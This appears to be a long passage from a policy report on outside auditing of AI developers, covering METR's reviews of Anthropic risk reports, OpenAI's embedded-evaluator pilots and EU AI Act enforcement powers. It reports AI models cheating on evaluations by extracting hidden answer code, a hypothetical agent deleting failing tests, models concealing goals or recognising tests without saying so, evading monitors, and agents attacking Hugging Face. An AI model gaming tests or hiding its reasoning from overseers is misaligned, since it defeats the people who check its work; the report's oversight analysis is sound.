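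The redactions were fairly small and covered how Anthropic filters data and trains its models, how its models differ between generations, and the state of its internal research. METR considered their scope, whether the stated reasons were sound, whether the redactions balanced the company's legitimate interests against the public's, and whether they were material to any of METR's disagreements. It confirmed that Anthropic had marked every redaction where it occurred, agreed that the details would plausibly help competitors, and found the redactions "justified on balance".

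METR asked Anthropic to summarise one group of redactions, about how the company had ruled out a dramatic jump in ability between Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4, and how Opus 4.1 differed. The final version disclosed that METR had received some details about how Opus 4.1 differed and an estimate of the growth in "effective compute", a measure that combines computing power with improvements in algorithms. It left out both the details and the figure. METR thought this was appropriate, but said that these were the only redactions material to its assessment of the claims, and that it could not directly verify the estimates. The redaction may well have been right, since a rival could use the figure, but it meant that readers had to rely on METR's interpretation of an unverified estimate they could not see.

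METR's questions also improved the rest of the report. An earlier version of METR's review listed 6 significant and 17 minor problems, and the final version listed 3 and 9. Anthropic checked the review for confidential information before publication and changed nothing.

### The disagreement about hidden reasoning

METR agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was low, but it disagreed with Anthropic, mainly about what a model can hide without reasoning in writing. Anthropic argued that a deceptive Opus 4 would have had to work out how to conceal its motives without writing any of that reasoning down, which it considered very unlikely in a model that made frequent mistakes on long tasks. Anthropic had also tested concealment by giving Opus 4 a harmless main task and a harmful side task to complete without being caught. When the model reasoned in writing first, it was "completely incapable"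 of leaving the side task out of its reasoning.

METR replied that hiding a goal might not require any planning. Training could make it natural for a model not to mention certain goals, or to recognise a test without writing that it had. METR called this "instinctual" misaligned reasoning and thought it unlikely in Opus 4, given experience with earlier models and Opus 4's limited abilities. The possibility still slightly lowered METR's confidence in Anthropic's conclusion.

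METR's argument is stronger. The experiment showed that Opus 4 could not avoid revealing a goal it had just been given in an instruction, which is weak evidence about a habit that training had built up over many attempts. The pressure on the chain of thought made such a habit more plausible. Anthropic's first answer would therefore have left METR too confident in the evidence people use to look for a model's motives.

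### Redactions in later reports

Anthropic kept the same basic arrangement for its February 2026 report on the sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6. It again cited misuse and commercial sensitivity as reasons for the redactions, and said it would ask every internal and external reviewer whether they were appropriate. METR (2026) read the unredacted text and applied its four criteria again. It published separate reviews of the versions dated February 11 and March 3, and set out the differences between the two reviews in an appendix.

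A document with no redactions may still depend on evidence that the public cannot see. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) covers part of a broader Anthropic risk report from the same month. METR had no specific redactions to judge for this review, but it had received additional non-public materials. It also drew on its earlier work on Opus 4.6, for which it had seen five passages missing from the public version and had answers to more than two dozen questions.

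METR wrote its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) itself, with the participation of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The report opens with a statement that, except where the text notes otherwise, no company's redacted information was important to METR's conclusions. This is more useful to a reader than a count of redacted passages because it addresses whether the missing material would change the result. However, its reliability depends on the reviewer's judgement and access.

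Outside reviews also take time. Anthropic published its next risk report on August 14, 2026. According to METR's *Updates*, its reviews of two sections followed on October 20 and November 5. Readers therefore had the company's account for more than nine weeks before any assessment from METR.

### California's rule on redactions

Anthropic began explaining its redactions voluntarily. SB 53 now sets minimum rules for redacting the safety documents that developers must publish under it. Developers may remove what is "necessary" to protect their trade secrets, their cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe the character of the redaction and the reason for it in the published version, as far as the need for secrecy allows, and must keep the unredacted information for five years.

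The rule is stricter than Anthropic's own standard in one way and looser in another. Developers cannot redact information just because it is "commercially sensitive"; it must be a trade secret or fall under one of the other grounds. But once information qualifies, the developer does not have to weigh secrecy against the public's interest in knowing it, as METR did in 2025. The rule also does not require anyone outside the company to compare the redacted and original versions. Keeping the original at least lets the attorney general examine it later, and large developers that fail to publish a compliant document face penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

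SB 53 also bars developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statement was reasonable and in good faith. This ban could matter more than the redaction rule for the worst kind of redaction, because a court might decide that a safety case is misleading if it presents the favourable evidence and blacks out a known reason to doubt it. The redaction rule covers only documents that a developer publishes to comply with the act, so it may not cover a voluntary safety case.

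### The dispute over fuller disclosure

Developers have reasons not to publish everything. Each person who receives an unredacted safety case is another possible source of a leak, and attackers target auditors too. In August 2026, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen a key for accessing public models and had later probed its public systems, but it believed they had reached nothing sensitive.

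Publication also gives everyone the same information, including people who want to get around the safeguards. A detailed description of a monitor could help an attacker avoid it, and future models may also learn from it, because developers train them on internet text. In 2025 METR suggested that Anthropic explore removing discussions of scheming strategies from its training data, so that a model would have to work them out for itself.

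A company may also search less thoroughly for problems if it has to publish what it finds. Anthropic's August 2026 report disclosed that the company had run 133 million exchanges with contractors over eleven months with its bioweapon filters off. The Next Web covered the disclosure under the headline *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. A competitor that had never counted such exchanges would have avoided the bad publicity. The concern is reasonable but hard to test, since outsiders cannot observe the searches that companies choose not to make. Outside scrutiny can also have the opposite effect. In the 2025 review, an outsider's questions led Anthropic to look again at its own training.

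The argument for fuller disclosure is that outsiders cannot rely on claims they cannot check. Stelling and colleagues scored the published safety frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria. The median score was 18% and the highest was 34%. They concluded that outsiders have a limited basis for judging whether current practices are adequate. Much of the problem was vague wording, such as promises to act "as appropriate", so removing redactions would not solve it. Developers would have to make claims precise enough to test.

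Some information may also turn out to be less sensitive than it first seemed. In 2025, METR could not publish Anthropic's checklist answers about pressure on the chain of thought. By August 2026, Anthropic's risk report discussed the subject at enough length that *Anthropic Risk Report*, a post on the blog thezvi (2026), gave it a separate heading.

The two sides are compatible on many points, because the public does not need everything that an auditor needs. A developer can publish its counts, its assumptions and the evidence against its claim, and show its code and training methods only to people bound to keep them confidential. A rule about redactions can enforce the publication. It would not have exposed the pressure on Opus 4's chain of thought, though, because the problem there was that Anthropic's first answer was mistaken. The mistake came to light only because Anthropic had agreed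 to let METR ask follow-up questions.

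## Access by agreement: what developers let auditors see and publish

Non-government auditors usually get a developer's internal information by signing a contract, which also limits what they may publish. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outsiders see what their employees see. The agreements OpenAI announced two months later gave auditors more access than before, but much less than OpenAI had promised.

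### The usual confidentiality agreement

In June 2026, METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under what METR called a standard non-disclosure agreement. OpenAI let METR query the final model and a "railfree" version, apparently one with fewer safeguards, and read the raw chain of thought. It also gave METR a guide to running the model as a coding agent and updated answers to a questionnaire from METR's Frontier Risk Report. OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to review and approve the text before METR could publish it.

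METR wanted to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's *time horizon*, the length of task (in hours of a skilled person's work) that it completes half the time. But the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same scaffolding. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The time horizon was about 11 hours when METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours when it counted cheating as success. Excluding those attempts gave 71 hours, with a margin of error from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR considered none of these figures robust. It still concluded that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art, partly because of benchmark scores OpenAI had shared. METR also based its view of the model's behaviour partly on incidents OpenAI had described to it.

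OpenAI had the legal right to block METR's conclusions about risk if they rested on non-public information. METR was free to publish anything that depended only on public information. The two had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check only for confidential information and intellectual property, and METR says it changed no conclusions, takeaways or tone as a result. But because OpenAI still had the legal right to block conclusions, METR told readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

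OpenAI reproduced parts of its contracts with auditors in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). One excerpt makes the outputs of unreleased models confidential, along with anything the auditor discovers by using them, and requires written approval before any publication. Another makes the terms of the agreement confidential. A third ends most confidentiality duties after two years but keeps them for trade secrets.

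Suppose an auditor finds that an early checkpoint of the invoice agent deletes failing tests in one run in 50, while the released version does so in one run in 5,000. Under the first excerpt, the early figure is confidential unless OpenAI expressly agrees to disclose it. If the auditor publishes only the later figure, the agent will look almost harmless, and readers won't know to ask whether training removed an earlier tendency to delete failing tests or taught the agent to hide it.

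METR raised a similar problem about GPT-5.6 Sol. It found the model's fairly open misbehaviour reassuring in one respect, because it suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. But if a later model showed less misbehaviour, it might only have learned to evade detection. METR said that a traditional pre-release test could not determine whether this had happened, because that requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

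### The pledges of September 2026

After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, Anthropic became the first developer to pledge to bring in independent *embedded evaluators* and give them employee-level access. These evaluators are external auditors who work inside a developer's premises or systems for a period. According to the blog thezvi, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made the same pledge on September 12.

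Auditors had their own reasons to want this access. Until recently, they often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model, and auditors cannot learn about those procedures by querying the model.

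On September 18 the AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group, published an open letter that more than 100 people had signed, among them the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton. *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) sets out five demands:

- Evaluators should have full editorial control. AI companies should not own or govern them, do other significant business with them, or make payment depend on their findings.
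- Each company should embed several organisations with different expertise, and let them report where they disagree.
- Evaluators should publish their methods, findings and terms of access. Companies may redact only for a limited time and to protect a short list of critical interests, and evaluators should be able to speak to the board directly.
- Evaluators need protection from retaliation, including lawsuits, and funding that will survive an unflattering report.
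- Their access should match that of highly privileged employees who do comparable work, except for customers' and other third parties' sensitive data.

Anthropic's first choice of evaluator did not meet the first demand. In mid-September it named the consulting firm Accenture, whose specialist AI business, Faculty, would lead the work. The two companies already had a joint business group, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out, and Anthropic would pay Accenture directly. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* adds that the existing partnership promotes Anthropic's tools to businesses, and that neither company's press release addressed the possible conflict of interest. Even if Anthropic never mentioned the partnership to the evaluators, Accenture would know that a damning report could hurt a product it helps sell.

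Anthropic did not answer NPR's request for comment. It has acknowledged that standards for evaluators' access, reporting and funding remain unsettled, and it was discussing pilots with nonprofits that would fund their own work. This would avoid the most obvious conflict of interest, but few nonprofits may be able to fund months of such work.

The pledges gained some political backing on September 29, when President Trump and executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. In this voluntary one-page document, the companies commit to four safety measures, including work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". Trump called it "morally binding". The accord does not specify how the reviews should work, so each company could still choose its auditor and negotiate what that auditor would see.

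### The dispute over editorial control

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in September that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" days later. In October Reuters reported, citing two people familiar with the talks, that both companies were seeking strict control over publications as recently as October 5. They feared that reports would expose trade secrets and that evaluators might carry know-how to rivals. Company employees might therefore watch the embedded teams, and evaluators working at one developer might have to stay away from others during that work.

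Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said the account did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications. However, it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new firms. OpenAI said it did not want approval over the full text of reports. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it had made major redactions.

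These replies do not resolve the difference between the September statements and the terms on offer. A right to approve a new firm's reports is editorial control, however the developer intends to use it. If Anthropic counts Faculty, its first embedded evaluator, as a new firm, that right would apply to Faculty's reports. One of Reuters' sources said talks between Anthropic and some evaluators appeared to have progressed by October 8, so the early demands may have been an opening position.

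In a second dispute, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers who had been closely involved with METR's report on Hugging Face. According to a post by thezvi, the ostensible reason was that they had shared information inappropriately during an outside safety collaboration. The post leaves open whether the dismissals were justified.

Mikita Balesni, one of the three dismissed researchers, has described seeing auditors negotiate with OpenAI for small improvements to their access the week Balesni left. Balesni asked colleagues why these talks were needed when Altman had already promised employee-like access, and says nobody had a good answer. All three researchers later said that the structure of OpenAI's agreements makes it easy for the company to hide what it wants to. Even if OpenAI had good grounds to dismiss them, their colleagues may have concluded that talking to auditors is risky.

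### OpenAI's four pilots

On November 16 OpenAI announced its agreements with four auditors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research will test whether models try to subvert their own alignment or control mechanisms, or those of their successors. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which rewards shape the model. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will review OpenAI's internal tests for deception, manipulation and reward hacking. Goodfire, which specialises in analysing model internals, will monitor training runs and help debug them.

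| Auditor | Length | Records | Staff contact | Limits on publication | Unredacted report goes to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Four months, with six people | Selected models and checkpoints; relevant code and training data; training runs with rewards and available reasoning; flagged behaviour | Employees OpenAI selects; Apollo may suggest others | OpenAI may request redaction of confidential information; employees' remarks need attestation or independent proof | Not confirmed |
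| METR | Not confirmed | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from one training run | None listed | Not confirmed | Not confirmed |
| Transluce | Six weeks from early December | A handful of models, at least one of them internal-only; raw chain of thought; selected tests; many transcripts; safety case documents | Researchers OpenAI approves | OpenAI may request redaction of non-public information; no results on internal-only models | Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board |
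| Goodfire | Not confirmed | Model internals during training runs | OpenAI's researchers are its main audience | Will publish findings; limits not confirmed | Not confirmed |

This access is generous by past standards. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues found no developer that gave outsiders more than 20 business days with a model, whereas Apollo Research now has four months. Apollo can also see the rewards that training attempts earned, which would be among the most useful evidence for investigating the deleted tests.

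Goodfire's pilot is a different kind of project from the others. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI describes its own researchers as the primary audience, and that they will use the findings to improve safety. thezvi likens this to contract work and notes a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. The work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but it will probably give the public less independent checking than the other pilots.

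### Scope, models and records

An agreement's scope determines which questions the auditor can answer. Apollo Research can examine only the claims, models and periods that it and OpenAI agreed on, and METR's first assessment covers a single training run. If the invoice agent learned to delete tests in some smaller run, METR could do flawless work and still miss the problem. Its report would be accurate, but readers might take it as an assessment of all of OpenAI's training. According to thezvi, none of the four pilots checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, although that is an auditor's main job.

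Short access periods also limit what auditors can test. NPR reports that SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' knowledge of biology, agreed on five business days of access to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra but received four, so it cut back its assessment. Auditors short of time tend to run their existing tests, which are the easiest for a developer to prepare for.

The choice of records can introduce a less visible bias. Transluce will review "select" internal tests, and OpenAI decides whether to grant requests for more. A developer could leave out its most embarrassing test without lying, or an employee could leave it out by mistake. METR has more freedom within its narrow scope, because it can sample checkpoints and transcripts itself and set its own priorities. If METR finds no misbehaviour in that run, the finding will deserve more confidence than the same finding based on records OpenAI had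 picked.

OpenAI may withhold material from Apollo Research if sharing it is technically infeasible, would create a security risk or would expose intellectual property. It has agreed not to withhold material merely because it is unfavourable, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. That promise is useful but hard to enforce, because the same document can embarrass OpenAI and be valuable to a rival.

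### Interviews and the auditor's own staff

Apollo Research may interview only employees whom OpenAI has authorised. If anyone else approaches its team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive, as NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports. OpenAI would therefore know about the conversation before an engineer who had seen the agent delete tests, and thought managers were ignoring it, could tell Apollo anything useful. After the dismissals, some such employees will probably say nothing.

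Even if authorised employees answer truthfully, they may know only the official account. In 2025, METR could check Anthropic's answers against the account of an employee who had not seen them. This kind of check is much less useful when the company chooses the interviewees. OpenAI replies that auditors can request people who are not yet on the authorised list, which helps when an auditor already knows whom to ask for.

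Transluce must also submit its staff for OpenAI's approval. OpenAI can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest, which are legitimate concerns when outsiders handle unreleased models. But it could use the same power to exclude a persistent critic, and readers of the audit would find that hard to detect. An auditor might also avoid proposing anyone OpenAI seemed likely to reject.

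The measures that Reuters described would also have drawbacks. If a developer's employees watch auditors work, they learn what concerns the auditors and can prepare for the next audit. Banning auditors from working at two developers at once would protect secrets, but fewer people could tell whether a behaviour is normal across the industry or specific to one company.

### Payment

OpenAI offers to compensate all its outside assessors, in money or in free use of its models, and says no payment depends on the results. Some decline the money. Transluce is taking no payment for its pilot, though OpenAI will cover the computing costs and provide equipment and a workspace.

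A direct fee gives an auditor a reason to keep the client happy, but refusing the fee does not remove the problem. METR has disclosed that its work with unreleased models and its free use of AI products "incentivize a cordial relationship" with the companies. Even an auditor with separate funding depends on developers for access to the leading models, and would have little to evaluate without it.

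The investigation of the Hugging Face attack shows that this pressure can affect a report without any request from the developer, in this case OpenAI. METR and Redwood Research told Reuters that nothing important to their conclusions was removed except by redaction, and they stood by their findings. They also said that not wanting to deter developers from inviting outsiders after serious incidents had influenced their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redacting.

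### Redaction, approval and attestation

Developers can redact a report, approve its text, or decide which informal remarks an auditor may cite. Each power removes something different.

OpenAI may ask Apollo Research to redact confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. The redactions can include the evidence behind a conclusion, which could leave readers unable to check it. Transluce accepted broader restrictions. OpenAI can ask it to redact any "non-public information", and it may not publish results on internal-only models. Apollo Research has argued that some of the most severe risks arise while a company is using a model internally, often long before release. If so, the ban on publishing could withhold results about some of the models that pose those risks. The Safety and Security Committee will still receive the complete findings and can act on them.

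A developer that can withhold approval of a whole report has more power than one that can only redact it, because it can block the conclusions as well as the evidence for them. Suppose auditors complete 20 evaluations and 4 are unfavourable. If developers block 2 of those 4, then even if every published report is accurate, the public will see 2 unfavourable results out of 18, or 11%, when the true share is 20%. The auditor can have the final say instead, as in METR's assessment of Claude Opus 5.5, where Anthropic could review and edit the summary but METR approved the final version.

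Apollo Research cannot publish anything it learns in conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it (*company attestation*) or Apollo establishes it independently. Suppose an engineer says that training rewarded deleting tests and that a manager decided to leave the reward alone. Apollo could look for the rewards in the training records, but the manager's decision may exist only in people's memories, so OpenAI could keep it out of the report by declining to attest to it. This makes evidence about the company harder to publish than evidence about the model. Apollo can, however, say that OpenAI declined and explain how this limited its conclusions.

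### Disputes and the right to report refusals

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out how Transluce can challenge a decision. It first raises the disagreement with its contact at OpenAI, then can escalate to executives and the Safety and Security Committee. If that is not enough, it can raise concerns with the committee directly. The committee is independent of management but is part of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so it is not an outside arbiter. Delay is probably the greater danger. A two-week dispute over one set of records would use up a third of a six-week pilot, and an auditor might sensibly give up and work with what it had.

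Transluce may also report what it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions. Apollo Research has comparable rights, which it calls "meta-transparency" in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and regards as essential to the pilot. These rights are a clear improvement on the contract that made its own terms confidential. If OpenAI refused Transluce's request for the results of a test, readers would know to be cautious about any conclusion that test might have contradicted.

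This term is probably the most valuable in the new agreements because it limits the damage the others can do. A company can still narrow the scope or refuse a document, but the refusal appears in the report. The term's one serious weakness is that auditors can request only what they know or suspect exists. Restrictions on talking to employees are therefore more harmful than they may seem, because employees could often tell an auditor what to ask for.

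### The AEF-1 conditions

The AI Evaluator Forum has tried to standardise such disclosures with AEF-1, *Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*, which includes a checklist on the conditions of an evaluation and the evaluator's conflicts of interest. Two of its conditions are that the developer did not exercise organisational or financial control over the evaluator and that the evaluator clearly disclosed potential conflicts. According to the standard, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days, so readers of SecureBio's checklist could see that its four days fell well short.

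METR and SecureBio have used AEF-1, and Transluce will use it to document its work at OpenAI. Adoption is voluntary, and an evaluator that reports poor conditions under the standard can still publish. Because few evaluations would meet every condition, this design is sensible as long as people read the checklist as well as the findings.

The most detailed criticism, Bak-Coleman's *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), compares AEF-1 with conflict-of-interest policies in science and medicine. The AEF-1 question is whether evaluators "simultaneously work for" the developer or a direct competitor, which leaves out someone who left the developer last month or has a job offer from it. The scientific journal *PNAS* counts competing interests from the previous 48 months. In METR's November assessment of Anthropic, the answer to the AEF-1 question was "No" even though one evaluator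 was in talks with Anthropic about a job.

Bak-Coleman also objects that AEF-1's rule against controlling the evaluator applies only to the developer under evaluation, so a competitor could control the evaluator without breaking the rule. For example, Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025, and Goodfire is now working inside OpenAI. If Anthropic still holds its stake, Goodfire would have to disclose it under AEF-1, but the stake alone would not disqualify Goodfire. Bak-Coleman notes that the public announcements do not show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

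The criticism of the employment question is persuasive, and a few more lines in the checklist would fix it. The general duty to disclose conflicts may already cover some of these cases, but it relies on evaluators to recognise their own conflicts. Strict bans would be harder to apply. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise will probably have crossed paths during their careers. A field this small may have to accept more ties than medicine does, which makes full disclosure more important. Bak-Coleman also argues that AEF-1 is too lenient about ties to family, friends and colleagues, and that it lets donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. Another objection is that AEF-1 cannot stop a developer from using future access as leverage, but this applies to any voluntary standard.

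### Critics of the pilots and OpenAI's answer

Many safety researchers said the November agreements fell far short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR that the auditors' access was very narrow and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. None could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Those messages could be the best evidence of what staff knew and when, because people wrote them before anyone was investigating.

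Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, made a similar case and pointed to the scope of METR's assessment. In October, METR had proposed a broad assessment in which evaluators would ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to what an employee studying similar questions would have. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the agreed scope was "less expansive". Transluce also says that its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access.

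OpenAI answered that embedded evaluations have no standards yet, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that it will share what it learns. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said auditors were getting deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use. OpenAI also linked the pilots to its commitments under the White House accord. thezvi objects that OpenAI did not mention Altman's earlier, much stronger pledge when it made that link.

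The point about standards is only partly convincing. No binding standard exists, and it is reasonable to test security arrangements on a small scale before letting outsiders read everything. But the AI Evaluator Forum had published its minimum conditions two months earlier, and OpenAI did not need an industry standard to know what access its own employees have. The promise of deeper access is more concrete. OpenAI and Transluce plan a second assessment, lasting about eight weeks, in early 2027. It would cover more models and how test results affect release decisions. OpenAI and METR have agreed only preliminarily to a broader assessment of OpenAI's monitoring and still have to settle its scope.

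The pilots have had little time to show which side is right. Transluce's six weeks of embedded work began in early December and will run into January 2027. Its account of what it requested and what OpenAI declined will provide early evidence of how the terms work in practice. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now leads the AI Futures Project, expects little from negotiation. He told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power", and he thinks that will change only when the law requires outside evaluations and specifies how extensive they must be.

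## What regulators can demand

Officials with legal powers can order a developer to produce evidence that an outside auditor can only request. The European Commission has had such powers over general-purpose AI models since August 2, 2026. American state laws mostly require developers to file reports, and the government institutes that test models before release depend on the developers' consent.

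### From a file of documents to the model's weights

The EU's AI Act places most of its duties on the *provider*, the company that develops a model or system and puts it on the market. Its rules on *general-purpose* models cover those that can do many kinds of task, such as the models behind ChatGPT and Claude. The act describes the most powerful of these as models "with systemic risk". Their providers must also test them for weaknesses, reduce large-scale risks, report serious incidents and protect them from cyberattack (Arab48, *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي*, 2026). The AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces these rules.

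Suppose the developer of the invoice agent also trained its underlying model, the model counts as having systemic risk, and the AI Office hears about the deleted tests. The Office would start with documents the developer must already hold. Article 53 requires providers to keep technical documentation up to date and give it to the AI Office on request. Under Annex XI, this documentation must include the model's architecture and size, the training methods, the reasons for the main design choices, the origin of the data and the computing power used. For a model with systemic risk, it must also include evaluation results and describe any adversarial testing and fine-tuning.

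The entry on what the model "is designed to optimise for" is the closest on the list to a motive, but the answer describes what the developer intended. The invoice agent's developer could truthfully write that it designed the model to produce working code, even if the reward program gave full marks to attempts that deleted tests.

If the file leaves questions open, the Commission can send a request for information. Article 91, in the amended text that the Commission publishes, lets it ask for the documentation and any additional information it needs to assess compliance. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information, set a deadline and mention the fines for a wrong or incomplete answer, and the provider must reply. The Commission describes informal technical talks with providers as its "first tool of choice" and keeps its formal powers for cases where talks are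 not enough.

"Additional information" seems broad enough to cover test transcripts, the rewards for training attempts and the record of the decision to release the model. But the AI Office can request these only if it needs them to judge compliance, and a month of wrong invoices is probably not a systemic risk. Loss of control, however, is one of the risks that providers must address, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). An agent that removes the checks on its own work is arguably early evidence of loss of control, so the AI Office would have a reasonable basis for requesting the records.

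Article 92 allows the AI Office to evaluate a model when documents have not settled whether the provider complies, or to investigate a systemic risk. The Office must first consult the AI Board, on which the member states sit. The Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. It can demand access to the model through an API, the interface that programs use to query it, or through other technical means, "including source code".

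The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) specifies what those other means can be. The Commission may ask for the weights, the infrastructure that hosts the model, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state while it runs. It may also ask for every level of access that the provider's employees have. This access is at least as deep as AL3, the deepest level that Charnock and colleagues proposed. For the model itself, it is the employee-level access that Altman promised auditors but OpenAI's pilots did not provide.

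The Commission can also require the provider to turn off logging of the evaluators' activity to the extent needed to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation. This makes it harder for the provider to learn the evaluators' questions and train the next version to pass.

Under Article 93, the Commission can request that a provider reduce a systemic risk if an evaluation raises "serious and substantiated concern" about it. It can also request that the provider restrict, withdraw or recall the model. In urgent cases, the implementing regulation lets the Commission keep a model off the market before formal proceedings begin, based on a preliminary finding that the provider has broken the rules.

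Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can impose the fine for intentionally or negligently breaching the rules, withholding information, giving misleading answers, refusing access to the model or ignoring a requested measure. Before imposing a fine, the Commission sends the provider its preliminary findings and gives it at least 21 days to respond.

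### Gaps in the EU's powers

Article 92 of the EU AI Act gives the European Commission access to a model but not to the people who built it. Orrick's *The EU AI Act* (2024) pointed out that the Commission could not directly interview staff, take statements or carry out inspections unless it took on the powers of a *market surveillance authority*, a body that checks whether products on sale follow EU rules. The Commission also could not collect a company's correspondence with outside lawyers qualified in the European Economic Area.

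Amendments that took effect in July 2026 partly changed this. *Article 75* now makes the AI Office the only supervisor of most AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying model. For those systems, it has all the powers of a market surveillance authority (ai-act-law.eu, *Art. 75a AI Act Supervisory and enforcement powers of the AI Office*), including unannounced inspections under the EU's general product rules. The AI Office would supervise the invoice agent because one company made both the agent and the model. If a different firm had built the agent on the same model, a national authority would supervise the agent, but the AI Office could still demand the weights from the model's developer.

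A request under Article 91 must specify the information sought, so officials, like voluntary auditors, can request only what they know or suspect exists. The AI Office has two partial remedies, a scientific panel of 60 independent experts and a confidential whistleblower tool, both described in Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*. An engineer who knew that training had rewarded deletions could tell the AI Office which records to request. OpenAI's agreement with Apollo Research makes that kind of conversation much harder.

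Finding independent experts may be difficult too. The implementing regulation requires the Commission to consider any contracts an expert has had with the provider or any other provider over at least the previous 12 months. A recent contract does not automatically disqualify an expert, but most organisations that know how to do this work have recently worked with developers, and the embedded assessments have added to those ties. Providers can object to an expert but cannot veto one, whereas OpenAI can refuse to approve Transluce's staff.

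### Who sees what the Commission collects

Almost none of this material reaches the public. *Article 78* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires everyone who applies the act to protect trade secrets, including source code, subject to the public-interest exceptions in the Trade Secrets Directive. Margoni and King (2026) describe the result as layers of disclosure, in which authorities get the sensitive material in confidence, companies that build on a model get what they need to use it, and the public gets a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the training content.

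That summary is meant largely to help copyright holders enforce their rights. A reader could learn from it which kinds of data went into the invoice agent's model, but not which behaviour training rewarded.

In proceedings that could end in a fine, the European Commission can require a provider to justify each claim of confidentiality, supply a redacted version and describe every redaction. If the provider does not, the Commission may treat the information as not confidential. It may also disclose information that is confidential if there is an "overriding interest", after giving the provider a chance to object.

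A company's documents may also end up in the case file against another company. The accused provider's outside lawyers and technical experts can normally read the whole file unredacted, provided they do not share its contents with their client. A developer that supplies evidence about a rival's agent therefore has to trust the rival's outside lawyers and experts to keep it confidential.

### The first requests for information

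The Commission used the new powers within a month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* says the AI Office sent its first formal requests on August 24, 2026. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives August 29, a Saturday. Mätzler's date is more likely to be right because his firm represents providers.

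Mondaq describes two sets of requests. One asked developers, including some of the most advanced, about safety, security, independent external evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. The other asked about copyright and went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a summary of their training content nor taken part in informal talks. The Commission did not name the recipients. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* notes that several widely reported security incidents had occurred at AI labs in the weeks before the requests.

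In October, Arab48 reported that the Commission was reviewing replies from more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese. Arab48 said the replies were about safety and security, but the number matches Mondaq's copyright group, so fewer companies may have answered questions about safety. A request does not mean that the Commission has found a breach.

Mätzler reports that the AI Office titled each letter "Simple request for information", which could mislead readers. Under the rules for AI *systems*, a company need not answer a simple request but can be fined for a misleading reply. For general-purpose *models*, Article 91 requires the provider to supply the information, and Article 101 allows a fine if it doesn't. The requests appear to have been binding because they concerned duties that apply to models.

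Companies will mostly answer these letters with documents they wrote about themselves. The questions about external evaluations could still be useful, because a developer that has told the public little about its auditors' access would have to describe that access to an office that can fine it for a false answer.

### High-risk systems and source code

The AI Act has separate rules for *high-risk* systems, such as those that screen job or loan applicants. An agent that repairs invoicing code is probably not one of them. In 2026, lawmakers postponed the start of the duties for most high-risk systems to December 2, 2027, and for those built into regulated products to August 2, 2028.

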